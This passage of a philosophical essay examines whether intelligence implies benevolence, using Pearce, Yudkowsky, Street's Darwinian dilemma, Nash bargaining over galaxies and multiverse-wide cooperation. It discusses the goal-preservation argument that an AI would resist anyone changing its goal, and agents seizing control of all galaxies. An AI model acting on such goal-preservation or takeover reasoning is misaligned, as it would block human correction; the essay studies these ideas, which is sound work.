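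Pearce's argument begins with science, which describes the world without placing anyone at its centre. But each of us seems to be at the centre, an illusion that natural selection favoured because it helped our ancestors spread their genes. Jane gives her own preference extra weight because she can feel it but can't feel the cow's. Pearce thinks she has mistaken a limit on her knowledge for a fact about what matters. If so, she is wrong about the world, which is a failure already on Smith's list.

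Pearce compares Jane with a woman deciding whether to spend her pension savings early. The woman can't feel how badly her older self will want to avoid poverty, but she would be foolish to ignore it. He thinks a slave owner makes the same mistake by ignoring her slaves' wish for freedom because she can't feel that either. Sidgwick had already compared other people with one's own future, but he used the comparison to question prudence. Pearce takes prudence for granted, and someone who thinks the distinction between people is fundamental can reply that the woman's older self will at least be the same person.

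Yudkowsky answered that Jane has no false beliefs about being special. She can know exactly how much the cow wants to live and still correctly work out which choice will get her the most burgers. If we call only altruists rational, the word will cover fewer agents, but the rest will be just as good at getting what they want. A paperclip maximizer could know your deepest secrets, if it needed them to manipulate you, and predict every argument you would make about happiness, without being moved by any of it.

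Yudkowsky is right that Pearce can't show from the scientific picture alone that every agent's aims deserve equal weight. Even if that picture privileges no one's point of view, it doesn't specify how much any person's or animal's wishes should count.

Pearce also needs a way to say that one creature's preference is stronger than another's, and utility functions can't provide it, because each agent's unit is arbitrary. If the cow's life is worth 100 to the cow and a burger is worth 1 to Jane, we can multiply all Jane's numbers by 1,000 without misdescribing her preferences, and the burger then scores 1,000 to the cow's 100.

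Pearce can answer that we should compare how intensely the two creatures feel, and that nobody seriously believes Jane's appetite is as intense as the cow's terror. This answer is plausible, but it gives weight to feelings, not to aims as such. If a paperclip maximizer felt nothing, its aims would get no weight, however consistently it pursued them. If a shortage of paperclips caused it superhuman anguish, its wishes would come before ours. Pearce accepted this last implication during the exchange.

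### Whether understanding suffering means caring about it

Pearce's main reply was that a mind indifferent to suffering hasn't understood it. In *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* he says of extreme distress that "being disturbing is intrinsic to the experience itself". On this view, someone who could describe every nerve signal in a burn victim but saw nothing bad about the burn would be missing a fact, much as someone blind from birth may not know what red looks like.

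In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, Pearce imagines a "full-spectrum superintelligence" that would know what every experience is like from the inside, as well as everything that can be observed from outside. He bases it on mirror-touch synaesthetes, people who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone touch another person. If you felt everyone's pain as your own, he argues, you couldn't wantonly hurt them. He accepts that a powerful machine without experiences could fill the world with bliss or misery without knowing what it was doing.

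If understanding suffering means being able to explain and predict it, Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer understands suffering and doesn't care. If it means experiencing suffering, Pearce has a better case, since it is hard to be in agony and not mind. But one commenter pointed out that we could equally say that anyone who doesn't want to maximize paperclips hasn't grasped their ineffable appeal. Yudkowsky added that, by Pearce's standard, no human could know what it is like to be a conscious paperclip maximizer. Pearce tried to imagine a mind that felt the value of both bliss and paperclips, asked how it would choose between them, and admitted that he was floundering.

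Even if felt pain always moves whoever feels it, it may not move them to help the original sufferer. An agent that perfectly reproduces the cow's terror in its own mind has a powerful motive to end the terror it feels, but the quickest way is to stop reproducing it. Similarly, a visitor who can't bear the groaning in a hospital ward may go home. The visitor understands the patients' pain well enough to flee from it, but would also have to care about the patients to stay and help.

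Pearce could reply that the agent stops understanding the terror when it stops feeling it. But people usually remember what toothache is like after the tooth stops hurting. If remembering a pain counts as understanding it, an agent can keep the understanding after getting rid of the motive. If understanding a pain requires feeling it now, a fully rational mind would have to be in agony whenever anyone anywhere was, which seems a strange requirement for rationality.

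One participant in the 2013 exchange admitted burning ants with a magnifying glass and enjoying it, partly because they were suffering. Pearce answered that the pleasure gave a false picture of the ants' experience, since panic isn't enjoyable for the creature that is panicking. Pearce may be right about some cruelty, but a sadist enjoys his victim's panic because he knows the victim hates it.

Pearce's view is most plausible for human beings. People who share another's pain often try to help, and a human with power over the galaxies might well abandon a cruel plan after feeling what its victims would feel. G Gordon Worley III, commenting on Pearce's essay, doubted that this would carry over to a superintelligence. Humans understand other people by reusing the mental machinery they use to understand themselves, and another kind of mind might not. The reply was that such a mind could take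 over the world but wouldn't be full-spectrum. That protects Pearce's claim, but it also means that an agent could control every galaxy without the understanding that is supposed to make it kind.

An agent that weighed your experience impartially against everyone else's might still impose a great deal. Pearce allows that a full-spectrum superintelligence, which would weigh experience this way, could turn your matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel", although it would never wantonly hurt you. It might do this even if you would rather stay as you were, and even though it would know exactly how you felt.

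## Whether the accidental origin of a value is a reason to doubt it

Pearce blamed natural selection for Jane's feeling that she was at the centre of the world. But natural selection also helped produce kindness and the horror of pain that Pearce wants everyone to act on. If that origin is a reason to doubt a value, we may have to doubt nearly all our values, and the critic's wish for dark galaxies is as open to doubt as the agent's wish for full ones.

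Upbringing and education raise the same worry. *Genealogy of Belief* (Srinivasan, 2015) lists an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. As a student at Oxford, Cohen learned to distinguish sentences that are true by their meaning alone, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", from those that are true because of how the world is. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had gone to Harvard mostly rejected the distinction. He could easily have gone to Harvard, so he had to wonder whether he accepted the distinction because of the arguments or because of where he had studied.

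Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, adapt a simpler case from Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You have lost your justification for the belief, but you shouldn't conclude that it is false (one species of baobab is native to Australia).

You can get the justification back by looking the trees up. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream about a snake biting its own tail. Yudkowsky remarks in *The Genetic Fallacy* that chemists now have enough experimental evidence for the ring to make the source of the idea irrelevant, but he thinks the source matters when we have no such evidence. It is hard to say what the equivalent check would be for a value.

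### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The best-known argument about the origin of values is Street's argument against moral realism in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006).

Street starts from the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Almost everywhere, people think they have a reason to protect their children and to repay those who help them. Hardly anyone thinks they have a reason to scream at an object because it is purple. A creature that took danger as a reason to approach would have left few descendants. She thinks selection worked mainly on basic urges, some of which we share with chimpanzees, and that culture and reflection then built on them. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel they ought to kill another male's young, and our considered morality would probably be different too.

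The realist has to explain how these evolutionary pressures are related to the independent moral facts. One option is to say they aren't related. In that case, Street says, letting evolution shape our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Our values might match the moral facts, but only by an enormous coincidence.

A realist may answer that we have long corrected our values by thinking about them. Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal. But we can only assess a value by relying on other values, and those have the same kind of history. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

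The realist can instead say that evolution tracked the moral facts, because ancestors who could recognize them had more surviving children. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better, namely that moral feelings spread because of the behaviour they encouraged. An animal clearly benefits from noticing a fire or a predator, but it is much less obvious how noticing a moral fact would have helped, beyond the behaviour that went with it. Parents who felt they should feed their children left more descendants because the children got fed, whether or not the feeling was correct. The simpler hypothesis also explains why people tend to favour their own group over outsiders, which many of us now think is a mistake.

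*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) argues that the main objections to the tracking hypothesis fail. But most of the debate has been about whether realists need that hypothesis.

Anti-realists escape the dilemma because they don't believe in moral facts, independent of our attitudes, that evolution could have led us to get wrong. Dale and Saad compare morality on this view to etiquette. If our attitudes to table manners had been different, the correct table manners would have been different too, so nobody thinks the history of etiquette shows that we are wrong about it. Street similarly thinks that evolution and many other causes gave us the values we start with, and that what is really valuable for us depends on which of them survive when we examine each in light of the others.

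### What the dilemma means for the galaxies

Suppose the agent in the opening case is a realist who believes it is an independent fact that full galaxies are better than dark ones. The agent should be troubled by how closely this belief matches what natural selection would tend to produce. A species that loves its children and wants more of its own kind would probably approve of filling the universe with them, whether or not that made the universe better.

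The same doubt applies to a critic who is a negative utilitarian. Their horror of suffering presumably began as an animal's aversion to injury, which evolution would have produced whether or not suffering was bad. If both sides are moral realists, both have reason to be less confident, so the doubt doesn't favour a lifeless universe.

The agent might try to show that its own values are an exception. Dale and Saad cite an argument by de Lazari-Radek and Singer that evolutionary explanations undermine egoistic values but not universal benevolence. Concern for strangers millions of light years away had no obvious evolutionary advantage, so perhaps reason produced it. But people probably reach universal benevolence by extending their concern for those around them, which does have an evolutionary explanation. In any case, the lack of an evolutionary explanation isn't evidence that a value is correct,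 since valuing heaps of 103 pebbles would lack one too.

If the agent is an anti-realist, learning about its history gives it no reason to think its values fail to match the truth. But then it also can't claim that full galaxies are better regardless of what anyone values.

The main realist reply to Street is that evolution could have pushed us toward true moral beliefs even if our ancestors couldn't detect moral facts. David Enoch supposes that survival is generally good. If so, natural selection pushed creatures toward a true belief by favouring those that valued survival, although the belief's truth had nothing to do with why it spread. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers a similar claim, that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. He argues that realists can accept one horn of Street's dilemma if this claim is true and the other if it is false, so evolution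 poses no new problem for them.

An obvious objection is that Enoch's starting assumption is itself a value judgment that natural selection would have given us even if it were false. Realists can answer that we check our eyesight partly by looking at things, and that this doesn't make eyesight worthless. This seems a fair answer to someone who demands a justification that assumes nothing, but less so to Street, who gives a specific reason to distrust the value judgments we would use to check.

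Street also doubts that pain is bad independently of our attitudes. She imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug and comes to enjoy the sensation that used to hurt. The patient still has a reason to let the leg heal, in order to walk again, but no longer seems to have a reason to stop the sensation itself. If pain is bad because the sufferer minds it, its badness depends on the sufferer's attitude.

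Even if the realist reply works, it helps the agent little, because it would show only that natural selection made our views about pleasure and pain roughly right, which the critic may also accept. The agent and the critic would still disagree about how much pleasure makes up for a given amount of pain, and there is no reason to expect evolution to have got that right. One encounter with a predator can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas one missed meal usually doesn't, so selection may have made terror more intense than any pleasure of eating. That would explain why many people feel that agony outweighs bliss, but it wouldn't show that they are right.

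The dilemma also doesn't settle whether realism is true. Berker (2014) argues in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* that for the most part we can't infer the correct metaethical theory from the evolutionary history of our moral judgments.

### The comparison with induction

Natural selection also gave us the habit of induction, which is expecting the future to resemble the past. We can't justify this habit without relying on it, since "It has always worked before" is itself an inductive argument. Yet almost nobody gives it up on learning that it came from evolution. Yudkowsky calls it an epistemic gift, something evolution happened to give us that lets us learn everything else.

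In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks whether he should trust a brain that natural selection built. He sees specific reasons to doubt it, because his ancestors' brains had to cope with life on the savanna, not with advanced mathematics. He also sees some reason to trust it, because brains that were hopeless at reasoning would have died out. He has to weigh these reasons with the same brain, since he has no other.

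He treats morality in much the same way. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, he points out that if you throw away everything evolution gave you, you throw away your whole brain, including the intuition that evolution is a poor source of morality, which was your reason for starting. He adds that science would never have appealed to people if they hadn't started with an instinctive notion of truth.

The comparison is a good answer to anyone who wants the agent to drop all its values until it can justify them from nothing. Some philosophers also use it against Street. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes the common response that if her argument defeats realism about reasons for action, it also defeats realism about reasons for belief. This would be hard to accept, because what we have reason to believe doesn't seem to depend on our attitudes. Street suspects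 that her argument does apply to reasons for belief too.

Evolution gave us both induction and our terminal values. It favoured induction because induction tends to produce true expectations, and an animal that refused to learn from experience which plants were poisonous would soon be dead. We can still test induction, for instance by predicting an eclipse and going outside to look. But somebody with the wrong terminal values needn't ever be surprised. A paperclip maximizer can predict everything that happens as it turns a galaxy into paperclips, and nothing it observes will be evidence that it should have made something else.

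Experience can correct some of what we loosely call values. People who expect to enjoy being rich may become rich and find that they don't. This shows that they were wrong about a means to happiness, but gives them no reason to stop wanting to be happy. A terminal value can be corrected only by the agent's other values, as when someone's sense of fairness weakens their dislike of foreigners. So the comparison with induction justifies the agent in starting from the values it has, but gives it no reason to think that they match anything outside it.

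### Why an agent would normally keep its goal

Suppose a paperclip maximizer learns that its goal is accidental. Its maker chose the goal by drawing a slip of paper from a hat, and another slip would have made the machine want staples. It could rewrite itself to want something more dignified.

It probably won't switch goals, according to the goal-preservation argument that Omohundro and Bostrom both make. It would judge the switch by how many paperclips would result, and for the same reason it would try to stop anyone else from changing its goal. Bostrom notes exceptions, such as when an agent has preferences about its own goals, or could better achieve its present goal if others could see that it had adopted a different one. The story about the hat is not an exception, because it doesn't affect how many paperclips any choice would produce.

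In an online discussion of a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Wei Dai questioned how widely this argument applies. Armstrong had defended Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and thought intelligent agents were very unlikely to converge on the same goals. Wei Dai observed that humans, who are the creatures best able to improve how they make decisions through philosophical reasoning, also tend to choose their goals that way. Perhaps the same philosophical ability is responsible for both. A large part of that ability seems to be a distaste for the arbitrary, so a sufficiently good philosopher might give up every goal except pursuing pleasure and avoiding pain, after concluding that the others were arbitrary.

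A participant replied with the goal-preservation argument. If an agent knows its goal, avoiding arbitrariness won't help it achieve that goal. Someone else objected that avoiding arbitrariness is part of being rational, which is useful for any goal. But this confuses beliefs with goals. Arbitrary beliefs about steel will cause a paperclip maximizer to make fewer paperclips, but the arbitrariness of its goal won't.

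Wei Dai answered that human beings don't have goals in the required sense. They have habits, urges and vaguely worded ideals, which don't seem strong enough to make a person think "I should keep this goal" after concluding through philosophy that it is arbitrary. It also isn't clear what it would mean for a mind that was rebuilding itself to keep these habits, urges and ideals. He wondered whether evolution nearly always produces creatures like us, in which case they could get real goals only by doing philosophy.

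He also thought that an agent that is not open to philosophical arguments about its goals might not be open to them about how it makes decisions, which would limit its power. The reply was that an agent can change its decision method to serve its goal if it foresees that another method would do better. Wei Dai agreed, but thought an agent that changed for this reason could end up with a worse method than it would have reached through philosophy, since it might fail to cooperate with agents that lived before the change.

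Wei Dai's doubt is convincing for creatures whose goals aren't fixed, but it gives no reason to expect them all to end up with the same goal. One participant pointed out that agents can care about their goal systems in different ways, which might lead them to different results. A person who hates arbitrariness might keep only pleasure, while another who hates inconsistency might keep a dozen values that fit together.

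### Would a brilliant mind keep a trivial goal?

In 2025 and 2026 the dispute came up again in arguments about self-improving AI. Some critics of the orthogonality thesis find it unbelievable that a mind could be reflective enough to outwit every rival and still pursue a simple goal left over from its training. They expect a mind's goals to become richer as its understanding grows.

Evolution gave people a liking for sex, company and play, and they mostly kept these likings when they learned why they had them. Evolution built us to spread our genes, but few people ever had that as a terminal value, so using contraception or writing symphonies doesn't show that we abandoned our original values once we understood their origin. We can understand the process that produced our goals without caring about what it favoured.

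A stronger argument is that a goal may stop making sense as the agent learns more. A machine built to produce diamonds may discover that nothing in its improved physics corresponds exactly to its old idea of a diamond. It then has to decide what its goal means, and the old goal may not settle that. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis accept this. They reply that a machine that sincerely tried to keep making diamonds could find some way to go on, and that different machines could do so in very different ways. It would be surprising if they all came to care about the same thing.

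The critics also argue that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence and keep their options open should do better than those that care only about paperclips. Defenders say they never denied this, because the thesis is only about which minds are possible. They add that an agent that has already taken control has no competitors left. The critics answer that even a sole ruler has to manage distant colonies, difficult physical conditions and its own mistakes, and that the British Empire broke up even though it had grown inventive and powerful.

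The comparison with an empire is weak if the ruler can make exact copies of itself, though nobody knows how stable such copies would be over millions of years. A simpler difficulty is that a paperclip maximizer can become as intelligent as possible in order to make more paperclips. So pressure to be intelligent doesn't have to change what an agent ultimately wants, unless wanting intelligence for its own sake makes the agent noticeably better at becoming intelligent.

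If the critics are right, the agent ends up pursuing intelligence, which would mean more computers and more energy to run them. It might lose interest in paperclips and still want the resources of every galaxy. One critic admits that such an agent would not be guaranteed to get along with human beings.

### When to wait

An agent can take the accidental origin of its values seriously without giving them up, by thinking longer before it does anything permanent. Suppose it is 70% sure that its present values are the ones it would endorse after careful reflection. Shaping the universe by the values it would endorse is worth 1, and acting on any others is worth 0.

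Acting now therefore has an expected value of 0.70. Reflecting first loses 5% of the universe, perhaps because some galaxies move out of reach. If reflection has a probability *r* of leading the agent to the right values, waiting has an expected value of 0.95 × *r*. This is more than 0.70 if *r* is above 0.70/0.95, or about 74%. If *r* is 90%, waiting has an expected value of 0.855.

An agent that was already 97% sure should act at once, since even perfect reflection would leave it with only 0.95. An agent that discounts the future by 0.01% a year would count 5% of the value as lost after about 500 years, even if every galaxy stayed where it was.

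The assumption that acting on the wrong values is worth nothing also matters. Dale and Saad point out that values may be badly mistaken or only slightly off, in which case acting on them still gives a tolerable result. The next table changes only the score for acting on the wrong values. A score of −1 means that the resulting universe is as bad as the one produced by the right values would be good.

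| Worth of acting on the wrong values | Expected value of acting now | Reliability needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.40 | 71% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 79% |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 95% |

An agent has little reason to wait and reflect on its values before acting if slightly wrong values would still produce most of what it wants. If they would waste everything, waiting can be worthwhile even when reflection is only slightly better than its present judgment.

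The agent's history affects the calculation by changing the 70%. Suppose the agent was 97% sure of its values until it learned that a careless programmer had chosen them, or that an advertiser had influenced it since childhood. It might reasonably expect values with that history to survive reflection less often, so it would become less sure and decide to wait. Learning only that it might have had other values shouldn't have the same effect, since that is true even of values that would survive any amount of reflection.

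All of this presupposes a standard by which the agent's present values could be wrong. For a realist, the moral facts are that standard, but a realist may have trouble justifying a high *r*. If Street is right that the tools we reflect with are contaminated, a realist who can't show that evolution led us toward the moral facts can't expect reflection to lead there either. If reflection leaves the chance of being right at 70%, waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, which is less than the 0.70 from acting now, so the agent should act now. Strong evolutionary doubt can therefore remove the reason for delay.

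Street's own anti-realism gives the agent a more usable standard. On her view, someone who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if that judgment wouldn't survive scrutiny by the rest of their values. The agent's present values can then be wrong even though there are no independent facts about value, and reflection is the right way to find out. Reflection can still go wrong if the agent gets tired, listens to flatterers or stops too early. If whatever the agent ended up believing counted as correct, any way of forming beliefs, including brainwashing, would be perfectly reliable by definition.

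An agent has no reason to wait if it doesn't care whether it would endorse its values on reflection. The paperclip maximizer doesn't care about this, so it is choosing between the whole universe now and 95% of it later. Even an agent that does wait is checking its values against its own standard, not the critic's, so it could reflect perfectly for a thousand years and still want to fill the galaxies.

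## Why agents that can affect one another have reason to compromise

Suppose that after its thousand years of reflection, the agent still wants to fill the galaxies, but discovers that another agent also wants to use them. The first agent may think the other's values are the worst it has encountered, but if the other can fight, the first also has to consider how much it would lose by trying to get everything it wants.

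Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that agents who want different futures can often do better by compromising than by fighting for everything they want. He stresses that they don't have to care about each other's aims. He has serious reservations about human space colonization, for instance, but is willing to let others pursue it, and hopes that in return they will take precautions against future suffering.

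### What each side can expect from a fight

Suppose two agents want all the galaxies for incompatible purposes, and each agent's utility equals the share of the original galaxies it ends up with. If they fight, the war destroys 20% of the galaxies and the winner takes the rest. At even odds, each agent expects 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40 from fighting, whereas an equal split would give each 0.50. So both should prefer to split the galaxies, however special each considers its own values.

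Now suppose A would win 90% of the time. A expects 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 from fighting, and B expects 0.08. These two numbers are the disagreement point, which is what each agent gets if they reach no agreement. A would now reject an equal split. But any split that gives A between 0.72 and 0.92 leaves both agents at least as well off as a war would.

The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. If A's share is *x*, A gains *x* − 0.72 and B gains (1 − *x*) − 0.08, so we maximize (*x* − 0.72) × (0.92 − *x*). A share of 0.90 gives 0.18 × 0.02 = 0.0036, and a share of 0.80 gives 0.08 × 0.12 = 0.0096. The product is largest at a share of 0.82, which gives 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0100, so A gets 0.82 and B gets 0.18.

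| A's chance of winning | Share the war destroys | A and B expect from fighting | Nash solution for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.72 and 0.08 | 0.82 and 0.18 |
| 100% | 20% | 0.80 and 0 | 0.90 and 0.10 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

When A is certain to win but war is destructive, B still gets a tenth of the galaxies, because A would lose more than that by conquering B. If A is sure to win without losses, B gets nothing, because A no longer has a prudential reason to compromise. If the agent in the opening case has that much power over its critic, any reason to respect the critic's wishes must be something other than prudence.

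Tomasik accepts that bargains favour the powerful and sees no way to avoid this. Even if an agent's utility function counts everyone's welfare equally, its agreement with a rival will still depend on which of them would win a conflict.

### Why multiply the gains?

Nash proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- The parties never settle for an agreement if another would be better for one of them and no worse for the other.
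- If their positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Changing the zero or the unit of either party's utility makes no difference to the agreement.
- Removing agreements they wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the one they choose.

Two agents' utilities have no common scale, but the third condition means that Nash's rule works without one. If we multiply all of A's utilities by 1,000, every product becomes 1,000 times larger, so the same agreement still has the largest product.

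The forum essay *Gains from trade* objects to the rule, arguing that a product of utilities makes no intrinsic sense. It also questions whether the fourth condition is worth much, since the process that produces the disagreement point wouldn't satisfy it.

*Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) describes a way to create a common scale, using the example of two Roman consuls who have to agree on a policy. Each consul scores a proposed compromise by the chance that a randomly chosen policy would be worse for him. If there are ten possible policies, and the compromise is better than seven of them for one consul and better than six for the other, it scores 70% and 60%. Those percentages mean the same thing for both men. This seems a good method for consuls who must share power, but one who could easily seize power would compare the compromise with doing that rather than with a random policy.

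### Rivals who are not exact opposites

A and B gain from their agreement only because fighting uses up resources. Tomasik points out that if a paperclip maximizer had a two-thirds chance of beating a staple maximizer, and the fight used up no resources, neither would gain by dividing the universe two to one instead of fighting.

Most rivals can offer each other more than that. Tomasik imagines a race for control of the future between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, and animal welfarists, who would get rid of most wild habitats to reduce that suffering. Each side scores total victory as 100 and total defeat as 0. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, their expected score is 80 and the welfarists' is 20.

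But the welfarists could start with the suffering animals that the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no larger animal depends on, and keep some of every species. Tomasik supposes that if the welfarists get *w*, the ecologists can still get 100 − *w*²/100. An agreement that gives the welfarists 20, as much as they expect from the race, can then give the ecologists 96 instead of 80. The Nash solution gives the welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88, so they gain 14 and 8 respectively, even though the race itself destroys nothing.

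The agent in the opening case and its critic might strike a bargain of this kind. Tomasik suggests that negative utilitarians could give up stars and planets they might have won if the other side agreed to run its computations without suffering, even if that were somewhat less efficient. A critic who wants galaxies left dark only because dark galaxies contain no pain might accept those terms, but one who finds a silent galaxy beautiful would also want some galaxies left alone.

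### Why agents might fight anyway

Some agents would rather gamble than share. Tomasik gives the example of an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. If the agent's utility is the square of its share of the galaxies, half of them are worth 0.25 to it. An even chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of the galaxies is worth 0.5 × 0.80² = 0.32, so the agent fights. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. An agent whose utility levels off as its share grows will instead give up a lot for a guaranteed share.

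Even the agent that prefers to gamble could do better by tossing a coin with its rival for everything than by fighting. An even chance of the whole universe would be worth 0.50 to it. *Parity Promotes Peace* (2013) studies this solution for a prize that the parties can't divide. In its model, two agents of similar strength agree to toss a fair coin, but if one is much stronger, it prefers to fight. If A has a 90% chance of victory, a fair coin is worth only 0.50 to A, while fighting is worth 0.72. A coin weighted to give A an 82% chance would be better for both sides than fighting, if A could trust B to hand over the galaxies when B lost.

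Agents may also disagree about who would win. If A and B each think they have a 70% chance, each expects 0.56 of the galaxies from the war. These shares add up to 1.12, so no division of the galaxies would satisfy both. They might correct this by showing each other their armies, but a weak agent has reason to hide its weakness. Bester and Wärneryd (2006), in *Conflict and the Social Contract*, study two agents who are unsure of each other's strength. They find that if fighting would waste only a little, any agreement must leave some chance of conflict. An agreement that always gave a generous share to anyone who claimed to be strong would encourage everyone to make that claim.

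Finally, an agreement has to last. If B accepts 0.18 of the galaxies and disarms, A may later try to take the rest. Distance makes this harder to prevent. Tomasik considers a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, which is about 110 million light years across. The most distant delegates would need 55 million years to arrive by radio, and the decisions would take another 55 million years to reach their home galaxies. Even then, nobody could easily check whether the inhabitants of a distant galaxy were keeping the agreement. He thinks it would be easiest to divide the future before anyone sets out, perhaps by sending the same mixture of factions everywhere so that they could monitor each other.

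### The ultimatum game

A and B can know that they should agree without knowing what to agree on. When A would win 90% of the time, B could end up with anything from 0.08 to 0.28 without either of them preferring war. If one of them is certain to insist on a split in that range, the other does best to accept it. For example, A does best to accept 0.76 if B is certain to insist on 0.24, and B does best to accept 0.12 if A is certain to insist on 0.88.

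The ultimatum game is a simple version of this problem. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. A second player who cares only about money and considers each offer on its own will accept $1, since $1 is better than nothing. But if the first player knows that the second refuses anything under $5, the first player's best offer is $5. In either case, both players can be trying to get as much money as possible.

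*Conceptual problems with utility functions*, another forum essay, concludes that being an agent can't consist only of maximizing a utility function, except in special cases such as a world with only one agent. Real people settle the ultimatum game by appealing to fairness. The essay argues that including fairness in the utility function, so that the second player dislikes being cheated as well as being poor, changes the game. If the new game also has several reasonable outcomes, the players need some further value to choose between them. The essay infers that some of an agent's values must be part of how it makes decisions, rather than scores for outcomes.

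One commenter replied that the difficulty arises because each player's best strategy depends on the other's, and has nothing to do with utility functions. That seems right about the source of the difficulty, but it doesn't remove it. Of two agents with the same utility function, the same army and the same rival, one might settle for 0.74 of the galaxies while the other held out for 0.82. So when the agent in the opening case says that it is simply doing what an agent with its values does, it hasn't told us what that is. Besides knowing which outcome it likes best, an agent with rivals needs a policy for dealing with them.

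*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* recommends refusing unfair deals, even when they are better than no deal. Its example is a game of several rounds in which you and an opponent each choose whether to cooperate. You get 12 points each if you both always cooperate, and 8 each if neither of you ever does. Your opponent, who can read your source code, offers an arrangement that gives you 9 and them 14. You would gain a point by accepting, but if your code shows that you would accept, your opponent will never offer you the 12.

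Two agents may sincerely disagree about what is fair, and if both always refuse offers they consider unfair, they will always fight. One remedy is to refuse such offers only some of the time. Suppose A and B are equally strong again, so that each expects 0.40 from war, and B offers A 0.42 and keeps 0.58. A thinks an equal split is fair. If A accepts such offers 55% of the time, B can expect 0.55 × 0.58 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.499. B would have done slightly better by offering half, so it gains nothing from greed. If B sincerely thought 0.42 was fair, they still avoid war more often than not. For this to work, B has to believe that A will carry out its policy, even when refusing means a war that A would rather avoid.

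### Cooperating without contact

These bargains require that each side can help or harm the other. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* argues that an agent may have reason to compromise even with agents it can never reach. The argument starts from what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, the idea that agents who reason alike will probably choose alike and should take this into account.

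In Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's example, 20 people each receive a letter and must reply "C" or "D" without talking to one another. Choosing C gives each of the other 19 people $2, while choosing D gives you $5. Whatever the others do, you are $5 better off choosing D. But if everyone reasons that way, everyone gets $5, whereas if everyone chooses C, they get $38 each. According to the letter, the participants were picked because they think about such problems in similar ways. Oesterheld says you should choose C because doing so makes it more likely that the others will too.

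Now suppose two agents are so far apart that no signal can ever pass between them. One wants happy people to exist and the other wants to prevent suffering, and each cares about this everywhere, including in the other's region. Each can use its resources to produce either 10 units of what it values, or 6 units of that and 8 units of what the other values. The table shows how much the first agent gets of what it values.

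| | Other agent pursues only its own values | Other agent cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| First agent pursues only its own values | 10 | 18 |
| First agent cooperates | 6 | 14 |

If the two agents reason so similarly that they must make the same choice, the only possible results are 10 and 14, so each should cooperate. The agent that values happiness makes sure its people don't suffer, the distant agent makes room for some happy people, and both get more of what they want.

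Whether this is a good argument depends on how we should make decisions. Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an action by what it causes. The first agent's choice has no effect on the second, and in either column the first agent gets 4 more units by pursuing only its own values, so a causal decision theorist wouldn't cooperate. Under evidential decision theory, an agent also considers what an action indicates about the rest of the world, and an agent's cooperation is a sign that similar agents are cooperating. Oesterheld finds the case against causal decision theory much more convincing, but admits that most philosophers seem to accept causal decision theory.

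The evidence also has to be strong. In the two-agent example, an agent gives up 4 units by cooperating and gains 8 if the other agent cooperates too. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of the other's cooperation by more than 50 percentage points. Few of us would claim to have that much influence, or apparent influence, over a stranger.

Oesterheld answers that the universe probably contains a vast number of agents. If a billion of them reason somewhat as you do, and your cooperation makes each one 1% more likely to cooperate, you can expect 10 million extra cooperators. The 4 units you give up by cooperating hardly matter by comparison. But some of those cooperators share your values, and they too will produce 4 fewer units of what you want.

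*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) takes account of how common you think each set of values is. Suppose a fraction *f* of the similar agents have the other values, and your choice is equally good evidence of what each agent will do. You gain 8 units from each agent with the other values who cooperates, and lose 4 from each agent with your values who does. Cooperation is worthwhile if 8*f* is more than 4(1 − *f*), that is, if *f* is above one third. If you are sure that everyone who reasons like you also wants what you want, you have nobody to trade with. Treutlein also finds that the gains can shrink quickly as agents become less confident that the others exist. In one model, they shrink roughly with the square of that probability.

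You would also have to know what the others value. Suppose each agent in the two-agent example has only a probability *g* of guessing the other's values correctly, and a wrong guess produces something nobody wants. Mutual cooperation is then worth 6 + 8*g*, which is more than 10 only if *g* is above one half. Yudkowsky warns that values are fragile, so someone who left out our dislike of boredom might give us one wonderful experience repeated forever. Oesterheld thinks this warning is somewhat exaggerated. We don't have to please any particular species, and if the values of distant agents are spread fairly evenly over a range, a guess that misses one group may well please another. But if the values form a few small clusters with nothing between them, a guess that is slightly wrong is worthless.

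Even if all the agents want to cooperate, they have to settle on the same compromise. Treutlein shows that to avoid waste they must all maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions. He thinks they might all pick the Nash solution without discussing it, just as two people who have lost each other in a strange city might both go to the main station. But the Nash solution needs a disagreement point, and Treutlein leaves open what that would be for agents who never bargain. It might be what each would do if it ignored the others, or something more harmful that each would do to strengthen its position.

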